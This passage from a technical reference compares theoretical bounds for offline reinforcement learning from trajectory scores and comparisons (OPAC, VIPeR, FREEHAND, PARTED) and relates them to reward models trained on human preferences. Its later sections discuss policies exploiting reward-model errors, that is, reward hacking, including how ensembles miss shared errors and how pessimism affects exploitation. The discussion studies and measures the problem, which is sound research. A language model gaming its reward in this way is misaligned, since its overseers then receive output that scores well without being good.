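- **Bellman error:** L₂ = Σ_h {average of (f_h − target_h)² − the lowest average possible with another critic in place of f_h}, where target_h is the candidate reward r_h plus the critic's value for the next state under π
- **Reward error:** L₃ = average of [Y − Σ_h r_h(s_h, a_h)]²

The subtraction in L₂ removes the part of the squared error that comes from random transitions, which no critic could predict.

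OPAC chooses the pair (f, r) that minimises L₁ + βL₂ + βL₃. If f were exact, L₁ would on average equal the value of π minus the value of the logging policy. Minimising it therefore selects the least favourable advantage that is still roughly consistent with the data. The logging policy has the same role here as the reference distribution in FREEHAND. OPAC then updates the policy,

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(f_h(s, a)/η)

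which makes actions with higher estimates more likely. After K rounds, it returns one of the K policies at random, to be followed for a whole episode.

OPAC never has to identify the reward of a single step. Suppose that in the two-step problem A really pays 0.75 and B pays 0.25 at both steps. The scores are equally consistent with 1 and 0.5 at the first step and 0.5 and 0 at the second. For the policy that always picks A, the exact critics are:

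| | First step: A, B | Second step: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Shifted rewards | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.50, 0.00 |

In both cases, L₁ equals the true advantage over the coin-toss policy, 0.5. The policy update is also the same, because it depends only on differences between actions within the same state. In the general proof, reward errors appear only as totals under the target policy and on the log, so the change-of-measure inequality applies to them directly.

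The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that the critic class can represent the values of every policy. The critic class must also be complete, as in VIPeR's theorem, for every candidate reward function. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and at least n rounds, the suboptimality is at most of order

H² √(C/n)

up to logarithms, where C is the state-action coverage of the best policy alone. The value of β that gives this rate depends on C, which the learner usually doesn't know.

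On this reference's reading, the logarithms hide another problem. The proof's error bounds must hold for every policy that OPAC might produce. With |F| possible critics, K updates can produce up to |F|^K policies, so the logarithm of the number of policies can reach K log|F|. The bound therefore does not shrink if K is at least n, and the best choice of K gives a rate of only n^(−1/4). Linear critics avoid this because sums of linear critics are also linear, so the number of policies that the proof must cover grows much more slowly.

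### The price of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order H²/√n. Their hard problem has one state per step and two actions, and the logged actions are chosen by coin toss, so C is 2. At each step, one action has a mean reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other has a mean reward of (1 − Δ)/2. Each trajectory's label is a single draw of either 0 or H, whose mean is the trajectory's total reward.

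Changing one action changes the label's probability by only Δ/H, so the learner can identify the better action at a given step only if Δ is at least of order H/√n. If Δ is slightly smaller, the learner chooses wrongly at a constant fraction of the H steps and loses about Δ each time, for a total loss of order H²/√n.

The constant is 1/1024, so the bound is little help in estimating the loss in practice. For H = 30 and 57,600 trajectories, the smallest dataset the bound covers, it guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.004 out of a possible 30.

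To come within ε of the best policy, a learner may thus need of order H⁴/ε² trajectories. Ren and Xie compare this with a lower bound of H³/ε² for rewards at every step, from a 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues, and attribute the extra factor of H to compressing the rewards into one label. But the two bounds come from different problems. On Ren and Xie's own hard problem, this reference's calculation gives a larger gap, and only half of it comes from adding up the rewards:

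| Label, if each step pays 0 or 1 | Noise variance | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reward at every step | 1/4 per step | H²/ε² |
| The sum of those rewards | H/4 | H³/ε² |
| One draw of 0 or H | H²/4 | H⁴/ε² |

The final factor of H comes from a label that is much noisier than a sum of independent rewards would be.

Ren and Xie's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √H, although they describe them as matching up to logarithms. The hard problem behind the lower bound needs a reward class for which the logarithm of its size is proportional to H, and including that logarithm raises the upper bound to order H^{5/2}/√n. The lower bound also fixes C at 2, so it does not show how the loss depends on coverage.

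### Comparisons instead of scores

For comparisons, OPAC keeps L₁ and L₂ and replaces L₃ with the cross-entropy loss of the labels. Both trajectories in each pair come from the same logging policy. The first one wins with probability s(γ × difference in total reward), where s is the logistic function and γ sets how decisive people are. The suboptimality is at most of order

√(1 + 1/α) × [H²√(C/n) + √(cHC/n)]

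with the constants

α = γ² / (2(e^{γH} + 2 + e^{−γH}))

c = 2b + (8/3)γH

The number b limits how noisy the log-likelihood ratio between two reward functions can be. It is the largest possible ratio of that quantity's mean square to its mean, when every label probability lies between 1/(1 + e^{γH}) and 1 minus that value. For large γH, b is close to γH, so c grows only linearly with the horizon. The exponential growth is in 1/α:

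| H, with γ = 1 | √(1 + 1/α) in OPAC's bound | Link-slope penalty in FREEHAND's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 150 |
| 10 | 210 | 22,028 |
| 20 | 31,150 | 485 million |

OPAC's factor is about √2 times the square root of FREEHAND's, because Ren and Xie's proof uses the fact that nearly certain labels contain little noise. At H = 10, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy rises by a factor of about 44,000 under OPAC's guarantee and about 485 million under FREEHAND's.

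Using separate weights for L₂ and the cross-entropy loss could tighten the bound further, because the large factor would then multiply only the second term in the brackets. By this reference's calculation, that would reduce the multiplier of √(C/n) at H = 10 from about 25,600 to about 4,700, not counting other constants.

Setting γ to 1/H removes the exponential, but √(1/α) is then about 3.2H, so the printed bound grows as H³. This choice of γ also rules out nearly certain preferences.

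### When every step must succeed

The change-of-measure argument requires a trajectory's total score to be a sum over its steps. Ren and Xie give an example where it isn't. A trajectory scores 1 if every action is correct and 0 otherwise, as with a proof that fails if any step is wrong. Each step again has two actions, and the logged actions were chosen by coin toss, so state-action coverage is 2.

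The correct sequence works like a password. Each logged trajectory matches it with probability 1/2^H, and a trajectory that fails rules out only itself. The expected loss is at least

¼(1 − n × 2^{1−H})

At H = 20, a learner needs more than 262,000 trajectories to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8. If the log recorded success or failure at each step, a single trajectory would reveal the whole password. Comparing trajectories would not help, because two failed trajectories have equal rewards and each is equally likely to be labeled the better one.

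Ren and Xie prove a polynomial bound for some objectives that are not sums, but only when the labels identify the step rewards reasonably well. They measure this with a coefficient that compares errors in step rewards with errors in the final score. In the password problem, this coefficient is at least H × 2^{H−1}.

### Why the 2023 lower bound still holds

Zhan and colleagues already assume in their lower bound that rewards add up over steps, so the reward class cannot explain why Jia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The policy class does not explain it either, because some memoryless policy is always optimal with summed rewards, and the change-of-measure inequality holds for any target policy, with or without memory.

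Zhan and colleagues measure coverage on only one side of the logged pairs, whereas Jia and colleagues draw both sides from the same policy. This distinction matters little if the two trajectories in a pair are independent, because the variance of their difference is then at least the variance on the covered side.

The results part over how the log was produced:

| Result | Total reward | Source of the log | Is state-action coverage enough? |
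|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, lower bound | Sum | Any distribution over trajectories | No |
| Jia and colleagues; Ren and Xie | Sum | One memoryless policy | Yes |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Product | One memoryless policy | No |

In Zhan and colleagues' hard case, the log contains only the trajectories AB and BA, which no single memoryless policy would produce. A reward function that is 0.5 too high for A and 0.5 too low for B at both steps gives both trajectories the correct total reward but overestimates AA by 1.

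Adding the first action to the state would make this log memoryless. But the log would then never contain the action A in the state "A came first", so state-action coverage would be infinite, as trajectory coverage is, and the results are consistent. Zhan and colleagues suggested that state-action coverage might be sufficient under extra assumptions, for example about the reward. For summed rewards, the missing assumption is about the log.

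Real logs often pool data from several policies, such as successive versions of a system. The inequality still helps if one of these policies covers the target by itself. If that policy is memoryless, produced a share w of the trajectories and has state-action coverage C, the variance of the error on the whole log is at least w times the variance on that policy's trajectories. Pooling then has the same effect as increasing C to C/w. This condition fails in the AB–BA log, where one policy always plays AB and the other always plays BA, so neither covers AA.

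## How coverage, horizon and effective dimension combine

The pessimistic bounds for tangent kernels all follow the pattern of PEVI's. If every penalty is at least as large as the error it covers, then

suboptimality ≤ 2 × width × E[Σ_h √(g_hᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ g_h)]

with the expectation over trajectories of the target policy. NeuraLCB and VIPeR each have one term of this kind. PARTED has two, one for rewards and one for next-state values.

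For linear rewards, the bounds for FREEHAND and OPAC have the same form, although neither method calculates a penalty. Suppose the logged data limit the error θ in the reward weights to θᵀΣθ ≤ w². Then the largest possible error in the value of a policy with average features φ̄ is w√(φ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄), which is again a width times a feature norm. Unlike methods that calculate a penalty, these methods average the features before taking the norm, so errors at different steps can cancel.

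Unless a source is named, the calculations below are this reference's own.

### Where each factor enters

VIPeR's bound is the product of five factors. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and writing n for the number of trajectories available at each step, they are:

| Step in the proof | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence width | H√d̃ | Targets can be about as large as H, and noise can push the weights in about d̃ directions |
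| Moving the norm from the target policy to the log | κ | The target policy visits each pair at most κ times as often as the logging policy |
| Averaging the norm over the log | √(d̃/n) | The determinant argument used for NeuraLCB |
| Adding up the episode | H | Every step has its own penalty |
| Splitting K trajectories into H groups | √H | n is only K/H |

Together they give κH^{5/2}d̃/√K, with one factor of √d̃ from the width and one from the feature norms.

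The width in Nguyen-Tang and Arora includes a factor of √d̃ because they allow the logging policy to react to earlier results. Their proof therefore measures each logged trajectory against a matrix built only from the trajectories before it, and their width has to hold however the logging policy chose its inputs. If the trajectories are independent, a simpler argument works. Data splitting fixes V̂_{h+1} in advance, so given the logged states and actions, the noise in the targets is independent of the features. The prediction at a single pair is then a weighted sum of independent noise, with a standard deviation of at most about H times the feature norm. Extending the bound to all S·A pairs at all H steps adds only a factor of √log(HSA/δ). The width therefore falls from H√d̃ to H, apart from logarithms.

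With one score per trajectory, the horizon can enter in other ways. In PARTED, the trajectory kernel can have H times as many directions as the kernel on single steps. For OPAC, the concentration lemmas of Ren and Xie make it possible to separate two sources of error. Combining each lemma with their change-of-measure inequality gives

- H^{3/2}√(C log|R|/n) from fitting rewards to the scores
- H²√(C log(|Π||R||F|)/n) from estimating the value of the next state

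where |R|, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate rewards, critics and policies. The H² in OPAC's upper bound thus comes from the next-state values and not from the scores. In their hard problem the first term matches the lower bound, so the gap of √H between the two bounds comes entirely from the second term.

With comparisons, logistic regression also multiplies the width by the link-slope penalty, or by roughly its square root in OPAC's bound.

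### Seven results compared

The horizon and complexity columns give the factors in the suboptimality, or in the regret for the two online methods. "Slope" means the link-slope penalty.

| Result | Feedback | Setting | Coverage | Horizon | Complexity | Link factor | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraLCB | Reward, one step | Offline | κ, best action | None | √d̃ as printed, about d̃ if repaired | None | One gradient step per example |
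| PARTED | Score per trajectory | Offline | Every feature direction | H² | D_eff, up to dH | None | Exact minimum assumed |
| VIPeR | Reward at every step | Offline | κ, best policy | H^{5/2} | d̃ | None | Gradient descent |
| FREEHAND | Trajectory comparison | Offline | C_r, at most the root of trajectory coverage | H² if transitions are unknown | Root of log bracketing number | Slope | Exact minimax solution assumed |
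| Verma and colleagues | Comparison of two responses | Online | None needed | None | D | Slope | Zero gradient assumed |
| PROSTO | Trajectory comparison | Online | None needed | H³ (H^{2.5} as printed) | Raises the power of K | Slope | Convex fit, polynomial time |
| OPAC | Score or trajectory comparison | Offline | √C, best policy | H² | Root of log class size | About √slope, for comparisons | Exact minimum assumed |

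The complexity terms are not interchangeable, even when papers use the same symbol. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues calculate d̃ from every action available in every logged context, whereas VIPeR's d̃ uses only the logged actions. Xu and colleagues define D_eff as the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which is infinite for a ReLU network.

### A worked case

Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and we want to lose at most 1 out of the possible 10. Coverage is 2 and the dimension is 20. Setting each displayed bound equal to 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms gives:

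- OPAC, with one score per trajectory: H⁴C = 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 trajectories
- VIPeR, with a reward at every step: κ²H⁵d̃² = 4 × 100,000 × 400 = 160 million trajectories

This is the wrong way round, because VIPeR receives more information. The ratio of 8,000 has four sources, and none of them has to do with the labels:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| VIPeR's bound contains κ where a tighter step would give √κ | 2 |
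| VIPeR splits its data by step | 10 |
| VIPeR's width allows for a log that reacted to earlier results | 20 |
| OPAC's displayed bound omits the size of its function classes | 20 |

The last row is the most misleading because Ren and Xie treat log|Π|, log|F| and log|R| as logarithmic factors and omit them from the displayed rate. The logarithm of the size of a class with 20 parameters is about 20, up to a further logarithmic factor, so it plays the same role as the dimension in VIPeR's bound. Including it raises OPAC's figure to 400,000. If every step has its own 20 parameters, the logarithm is about 200 and the figure is 4 million. VIPeR's figure is also 4 million if its trajectories are independent and its proof uses √κ, so under these assumptions the two bounds require about the same amount of data.

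Including the constants would raise these numbers further. The lemma for OPAC's next-state values has a constant of 256/3, which alone multiplies the number of trajectories by about 85. With comparisons instead of scores, OPAC's displayed terms require about 1.3 billion pairs, again before including the size of the classes.

### When the function class is rich

A dimension of 20 is realistic for a small linear model. For a kernel with infinitely many features, the complexity terms grow with the data, so the bounds may shrink much more slowly or not at all.

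A kernel class is infinite, so OPAC's proof has to use a covering number in place of the number of functions. Pavlovic and colleagues give an upper bound on the logarithm of the covering number with exponent 2/(α−1), the same as for PROSTO's noise. For a ReLU network with 20 inputs, this exponent is 38. The estimate used earlier for FREEHAND is much smaller, and with the best choice of accuracy it grows as n^0.66.

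In the worked case, OPAC's condition then changes from n = 20,000 to n = 20,000 × n^0.66, which gives about 3 trillion trajectories. This figure does not account for the policies, which have a larger covering number than the critics because a sum of K critics, scaled as in the algorithm, can have a norm √K times that of a single critic.

In VIPeR's bound, the effective dimension grows instead. For d = 20, the table shows how the bounds change with n, both at the worst-case rate n^{(d+1)/(2d)} that Nguyen-Tang and Arora quote and at the corrected rate n^{(d−1)/d}:

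| Bound | Quoted rate, d̃ = n^0.525 | Corrected rate, d̃ = n^0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuraLCB as printed, √(d̃/n) | n^−0.24 | n^−0.025 |
| NeuraLCB repaired, d̃/√n | n^0.025 | n^0.45 |
| VIPeR, d̃/√n | n^0.025 | n^0.45 |

NeuraLCB's printed bound still shrinks with more data in both columns. Halving it takes about 19 times as much data at the quoted rate and 2^40 (about a trillion) times as much at the corrected rate. VIPeR's bound grows with more data in both columns, which weakens the guarantee.

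A bound with √d̃ shrinks whenever d̃ grows more slowly than n. A second factor of √d̃ turns this into a bound with d̃, which shrinks only if d̃ grows more slowly than √n. NeuraLCB's apparent advantage comes from an error in its confidence width.

Independent trajectories would remove the extra √d̃ from VIPeR's width, so its bound would shrink at the rates in the first row. These rates are worst cases, and a learner can calculate the actual d̃ from the log before relying on either bound.

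### The missing theorem

None of the seven results bounds the loss of a policy that neural networks learn from a fixed log of trajectory comparisons. OPAC comes closest, since its rewards and critics could come from a ball of functions in the tangent kernel's space. But its theorem assumes an exact joint minimum over both, and it does not cover networks trained by gradient descent.

Most of the necessary steps already exist:

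1. Verma and colleagues bound the error in a reward difference that a wide network learns from comparisons. Their argument extends to trajectories if the features are sums or stacks of gradients, as in PARTED. It also needs the limit on fitted differences described earlier.
2. If one memoryless policy produced the log, the change-of-measure inequality in Ren and Xie carries errors in total reward over to a new policy at a cost of HC.
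3. VIPeR estimates next-state values with trained networks when the log covers only the best policy, provided its regulariser noise is repaired.
4. Splitting the log by step removes the covering number from those estimates.
5. The argument of Jin and colleagues turns valid penalties into a bound on suboptimality.

The theory still lacks a penalty for the learned rewards that is large enough to be valid and shrinks as the logged dataset grows. Replacing PARTED's squared loss with the cross-entropy loss on the comparisons does not provide one, for a reason unrelated to training.

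In a comparison, any constant added to all the rewards at one step cancels, because both trajectories pass through that step. Trajectory scores at least determine the sum of these constants. Comparisons determine none of them. In a tabular problem with d state-action pairs at each step, let v be the direction that adds 1 to every reward at step h. The difference between two logged trajectories is always orthogonal to v, so along v the matrix of the log contains only the regularisation constant λ. PARTED's penalty uses the feature vector of a single step, which is not orthogonal to v. Its squared norm is therefore always at least

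1/(dλ)

The lower limit with scores was (1 − 1/H)/(dλ), which is zero for a single step (H = 1), but with comparisons the problem occurs even in that case.

In the example with one state, two steps and actions A and B, the norm never falls below 0.71 when λ = 1, however many pairs the log contains. The norm also has a lower limit with a wide ReLU network, because the network's tangent kernel can represent a constant function. For 20 inputs and λ = 1, the norm starts at 0.71 and cannot fall below about 0.09. As with scores, clipping can then set every estimate to zero, so the learner can no longer tell the actions apart.

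### A possible repair

FREEHAND avoids the same difficulty by subtracting a reference distribution's value from each policy's value. A single-step version of this might fix the backward pass. The following is a conjecture, supported by a calculation for the main step.

With the logging policy as the reference, let A_h(s, a) be the quantity from the previous section, calculated for the total reward instead of its error. It then measures the gain from taking action a instead of the logging policy's choice. The expected sum of A_h along a trajectory of a policy π is the value of π minus that of the logging policy. A learner can therefore treat A_h as the reward at step h, run an ordinary backward pass, and find the same best policy. Constants cancel in A_h. So does any other change to the rewards that leaves the logged comparisons unaffected, at least in the states and actions the logging policy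 visits.

The matching feature vector, ψ_h(s, a), is the expected trajectory feature after taking a in s, minus the expected feature when the logging policy chooses the action. In the example, where the log consists of coin-toss trajectories, ψ_1(A) is (1/2, −1/2, 0, 0). After 10,000 comparisons, its norm is 0.007, a hundredth of the norm that PARTED would use.

The general case follows from the variance argument in the previous section. On the log, the vectors ψ_h are uncorrelated across steps, so the sum of their covariances is at most the covariance of the whole trajectory's features. That is half the covariance of the difference between two independent trajectories. Apart from sampling error in the matrix, the average squared norms, added over all steps, are then at most D/(2N), where N is the number of comparisons and D is the log-determinant of the difference kernel. Moving to the target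 policy with state-action coverage C gives

expected sum of the norms ≤ √(HCD/(2N))

Multiplying by a width of √D times the link-slope penalty, and adding VIPeR's term for the next-state values, suggests a bound of order

slope × D√(HC/N) + CH^{5/2}d̃/√N

In the worked case, where D = d̃ = 20, the first term alone would require about 4 trillion comparisons. Almost all of that comes from the square of the link-slope penalty.

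It remains unproved that ψ_h can be estimated accurately enough. ψ_h depends on the logging policy and the transition probabilities, which the learner would have to estimate from the log. An error in ψ_h is harmless if it lies in a direction that the comparisons cover well. But if it has even a small component in a direction about which the comparisons give no information, the penalty for that component is divided by √λ instead of √N. Subtracting one average of logged features from another removes the constants exactly. Where transitions are nearly deterministic, an estimate of ψ_h would also have to cancel, almost exactly, the shifts between steps that depend on the next state. A proof would need to show that errors in these directions shrink at least as fast as 1/√N.

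## Whether the bounds describe reward models trained on logged human preferences

The largest gap in the theory is the missing theorem about trajectories, but language models don't need one when a whole response counts as one action. Every factor of H then disappears, and the pessimistic version of Verma and colleagues' error bound can be used instead. The remaining issues are coverage, the link-slope penalty, the effective dimension and the lazy regime. Calculations without a named source are this reference's own.

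### Coverage of long responses

Suppose the logging policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 1/2, so the whole response has probability 2^−100. If the target policy always gives this response, the ratio of its probability to the logging policy's is about 10^30, and a log of any realistic size almost certainly won't contain the response.

Coverage can be much better when measured in terms of features. In their 2025 analysis of noisy preference labels, Zhou and colleagues use a relative condition number, κ. Let x be the feature difference between a response from the target policy and one from a reference policy. For each direction w, they divide the average of (w·x)² by the same average over logged pairs. κ is the largest such ratio over all w.

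Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a logged response is one of two words, picked by coin toss, and the reward is a sum with one unknown weight per position. For a target policy that always writes the same 100 words, κ is 50.5. The log has plenty of information about each word in the target response, even though it contains no copy of the whole response.

A rich kernel does not have this advantage. The tangent kernel of a ReLU network is non-singular on any finite set of inputs if no two are parallel, so some direction w separates the target response from all the others. The ratio along w is 2^99, which again makes κ close to 10^30. But a reward function that singled out the target response in this way would need a very large norm, and the regularised penalty depends on that norm. For a tangent kernel, it is better to calculate the penalty itself than to rely on κ.

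Features don't always help in linear problems either. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that feature-level coverage never exceeds the largest probability ratio, but its lower bound uses a problem where each response has its own feature and coverage grows as e^R. Here R limits how far the target's parameters can be from the logging policy's. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) adds that coverage can be poor even if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, because the covariance of the compared pairs may have tiny eigenvalues.

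Another way to avoid the factor of 10^30 is to aim for a less extreme policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a base policy and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. This makes any response at most n times as likely as under the base policy, so if the base policy generated the logged responses, coverage is at most n for responses of any length.

KL regularisation has a similar effect. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy from a reference policy is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the probability ratio. Most language-model training maximises

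average reward − η × KL divergence from the reference policy

If rewards lie between 0 and B, the best policy for this objective makes no response more than e^{B/η} times as likely as the reference policy does. With B = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is 22,026, which is large but doesn't depend on the length of the response.

### Short clips in control tasks

In control tasks, people usually compare short clips instead of whole episodes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and used about 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) compares clips of 5, 10 and 20 steps on five tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems.

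Clips reduce the link-slope penalty because it then depends on the clip length L instead of the episode length. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the penalty is about 150 for a 5-step clip, 485 million for a 20-step clip, and 10^217 for a full episode of 500 steps.

However, the learner has to add up errors from many clips. When people compare whole episodes, the change-of-measure argument behind OPAC multiplies the typical error on a logged comparison by about √(HC). When they compare clips, the argument applies to each of the H/L segments, and the factor becomes roughly H√(C/L). For H = 500 and L = 20, this is five times larger, a small increase compared with the 10^217 that clips avoid.

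The trajectory kernel changes too. A clip can start anywhere in an episode, so PARTED's separate block of features for each step no longer fits. The natural choice is PROSTO's, with one reward function for all steps:

K(c, c′) = the sum of k(x_i, x′_j) over all steps i of clip c and j of clip c′

When clips have equal length, the labels still can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. This was harmless for PROSTO, whose episodes all have the same length. But if an episode ends when the robot falls over, a constant that is too low can give falling early a higher total reward than staying upright.

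### How people label

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in the InstructGPT paper, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If all labellers followed the same Bradley–Terry model and every pair had the same reward difference, they would prefer the higher-reward response 84% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 1.65 and an inverse link slope of 7.4. The inverse slope is thus fairly small for a typical pair. But the bounds use the pair with the largest reward difference, and a single difference of 5 raises the inverse slope to 150.

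Labellers may also disagree because they want different things. Suppose a third of them rank three responses a, b, c, a third rank them b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two-thirds of the time. No reward function can produce this pattern. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every pair, however many labels there are. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* makes the general point that the error from a wrong model need not vanish with more preference data.

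The training procedure also differs from the theory. The InstructGPT team trained their reward model for only one epoch because it overfitted easily, whereas Verma and colleagues' theorem requires a gradient of exactly zero.

For the lazy regime, the width condition of Verma and colleagues requires at least 10^70 units per layer for 100,000 comparisons, while the internal vectors of Llama 2 7B have 4,096 entries. Real reward models also start from pretrained weights instead of random ones, which could bring them closer to a kernel method, though not to the kernel in the theorems. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 language tasks with small datasets and found that fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method when the task was phrased as predicting a missing word. A reward model usually has a new output layer instead, so this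 result may not carry over.

### Pessimism against KL regularisation

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* tests pessimism on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human preferences. Its method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly takes the best of 64 summaries according to that model. It then lowers their reward relative to summaries from a reference policy, while still fitting the human labels. All the models had about a billion parameters, and a larger language model judged the final summaries against human-written ones:

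| Reward model | KL regularisation | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without regularisation, the ordinary reward model led to terrible summaries and the pessimistic one did not. The theory predicts this failure, and pessimism is its proposed remedy. But the pessimistic model beat ordinary KL regularisation by only 0.6 percentage points on summaries. The gap was larger on film reviews, where the aim was to write positive text. There the pessimistic model scored 98.3% and KL regularisation scored 91.8%.

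The last row of the table has a KL divergence of 114, which means that some response is at least e^114, or about 10^49, times as likely under the learned policy as under the reference policy. A bound that measures coverage by probability ratios would be useless here, yet the policy did well. The paper's own theorem doesn't apply to this policy, since it is limited to best-of-n sampling. The weight on the human labels was also a standard setting, not the value from the theorem.

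Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a penalty that looks more like the one in the bounds. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector s that keeps mainly the information relevant to preferences. During policy training they subtract a multiple of

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of s over responses from the model before reinforcement learning. This is a feature norm like those in the earlier sections, except that Σ comes from one model's responses instead of compared pairs, and the network has learned the features.

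The reward models were trained on Anthropic's human preference data, and GPT-4 judged the final policies. The table shows how often the policy with this penalty won and lost against one trained on the same reward model with KL regularisation. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Base model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0% won, 13.0% lost | 30.0% won, 24.2% lost |
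| Mistral 7B | 50.7% won, 15.9% lost | 33.3% won, 27.2% lost |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.2% won, 17.0% lost | 31.6% won, 27.5% lost |

The penalty beat KL regularisation in every case, but on helpfulness this may be mostly because KL regularisation limited the policy's improvement. For Llama 2, the penalised policy was only slightly more helpful than one trained without regularisation (28.2% won, 24.2% lost).

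Miao and colleagues also report that responses exploiting errors in the reward model are outliers in InfoRM's compressed vectors, but not in the features of a standard reward model. This is a problem for the tangent-kernel account, in which the features are fixed before the network is trained on any preferences.

### What an ensemble can miss

Many practical methods estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several reward models, much as VIPeR does with its networks. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for this from the KL-regularised objective. If r is uncertain, the learner should replace it with

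−η log E[e^{−r/η}]

For a large η this is the mean of the ensemble, and for a small η it is close to the lowest prediction. If r is Gaussian, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2η, whereas the bounds in the earlier sections subtract a multiple of the standard deviation.

Miao and colleagues tested ensembles with three rules for combining predictions: the mean, the lowest prediction, and the mean minus a variance penalty. They compared all three against the same InfoRM policies. On helpfulness prompts, the two pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean with Llama 2 but clearly worse with Mistral and Qwen.

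Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain one way that ensembles fail. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five models, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the variance of the average's error is 0.84, but the expected variance of the scores around their average is only 0.16. The models mostly agree, even when they are wrong. Adding models would not help much, since the variance of the average's error can't fall below 0.8. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the models can't be detected from the scores alone, so detecting one takes outside information about quality.

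They also bound how much a search can exploit such errors. If the errors have Gaussian-like tails, a search over K candidates chooses a response whose score is too high by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the average's error, excluding any constant offset for the prompt. For v = 0.84 and K = 64, the bound is 2.6.

If labellers tend to prefer long answers whether or not they are better, every model in the ensemble learns the same bias, and the ensemble shows no disagreement about it. VIPeR's theorem rules out such shared errors by assuming that the network class can represent the truth. The ensemble's only errors then come from limited data, and its added noise is large enough to reveal them as disagreement between the models.

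*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. One trains small networks on top of a language model's embedding and pulls each back towards its own starting weights, as in VIPeR. Another puts a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights, which gives the linear feature norm of Zhu and colleagues. The language model's size and initialisation mattered most, and starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling worked better than starting from a generic one. The features therefore seem to matter more than the uncertainty formula.

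*RewardUQ* computes the interval for a pair of responses by adding their separate uncertainties, which can make the interval wider than one computed with the difference kernel.

Pessimism can also do harm if training continues after the offline stage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training made reasoning models exploit reward errors more during later online training.

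### Faster rates with KL regularisation

With KL regularisation, if the estimated reward has a small error with variance v within each prompt, the resulting policy loses only about v/(2η) on the regularised objective. The loss depends on the square of the error because the objective is flat near its maximum.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, prove a bound of this kind for a pessimistic learner. Their labels are private, meaning that each one has a known chance of being flipped. Without the flipping, the loss is at most of order

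(1/η) × D² e^B log 𝒩 / n

where 𝒩 is a covering number and D² measures how well the reference policy's responses cover the best regularised policy. The loss shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The factor e^B for the reward range remains.

The faster rate helps only once the reward estimates are good. With η = 0.1, an error of 0.2 leads to a shortfall of about 0.2, no improvement on the ordinary bound, while an error of 0.02 leads to a shortfall of about 0.002, a tenth of the error. Both shortfalls are relative to the best *regularised* policy, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

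*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains the same rate without pessimism. Every policy that such a learner could produce stays within a factor of e^{B/η} of the reference policy, so a log sampled from the reference policy covers all of them to some extent. KL regularisation therefore partly serves the purpose of a pessimism penalty, which is consistent with the near-tie on TL;DR. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the KL term has stayed in use, while other regularisers often appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

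### How small the effective dimension would have to be

Suppose we have 100,000 comparisons and coverage of 10, and want a bound of at most 0.1 on the loss. Zhou and colleagues bound the loss of a pessimistic policy by the confidence width times √(dκ), up to a constant. The width is itself of order √(d/n) times the link-slope penalty. Without the link-slope penalty and constants, the condition is

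d√(10/100,000) ≤ 0.1

so the effective dimension d can be at most 10.

One factor of √d is unnecessary. The penalty averages the features before taking their length, and the length of that average is at most √κ, not √(dκ). This raises the limit to 100. A proof that uses the low noise of nearly certain labels, as OPAC's does, would also replace the link-slope penalty with about its square root. The limits on the effective dimension are then:

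| Bound, with C for coverage | Slope ignored | Differences near 0 | Differences up to 2 | Differences up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slope × d√(C/n) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| slope × √(dC/n) | 100 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 0.004 |
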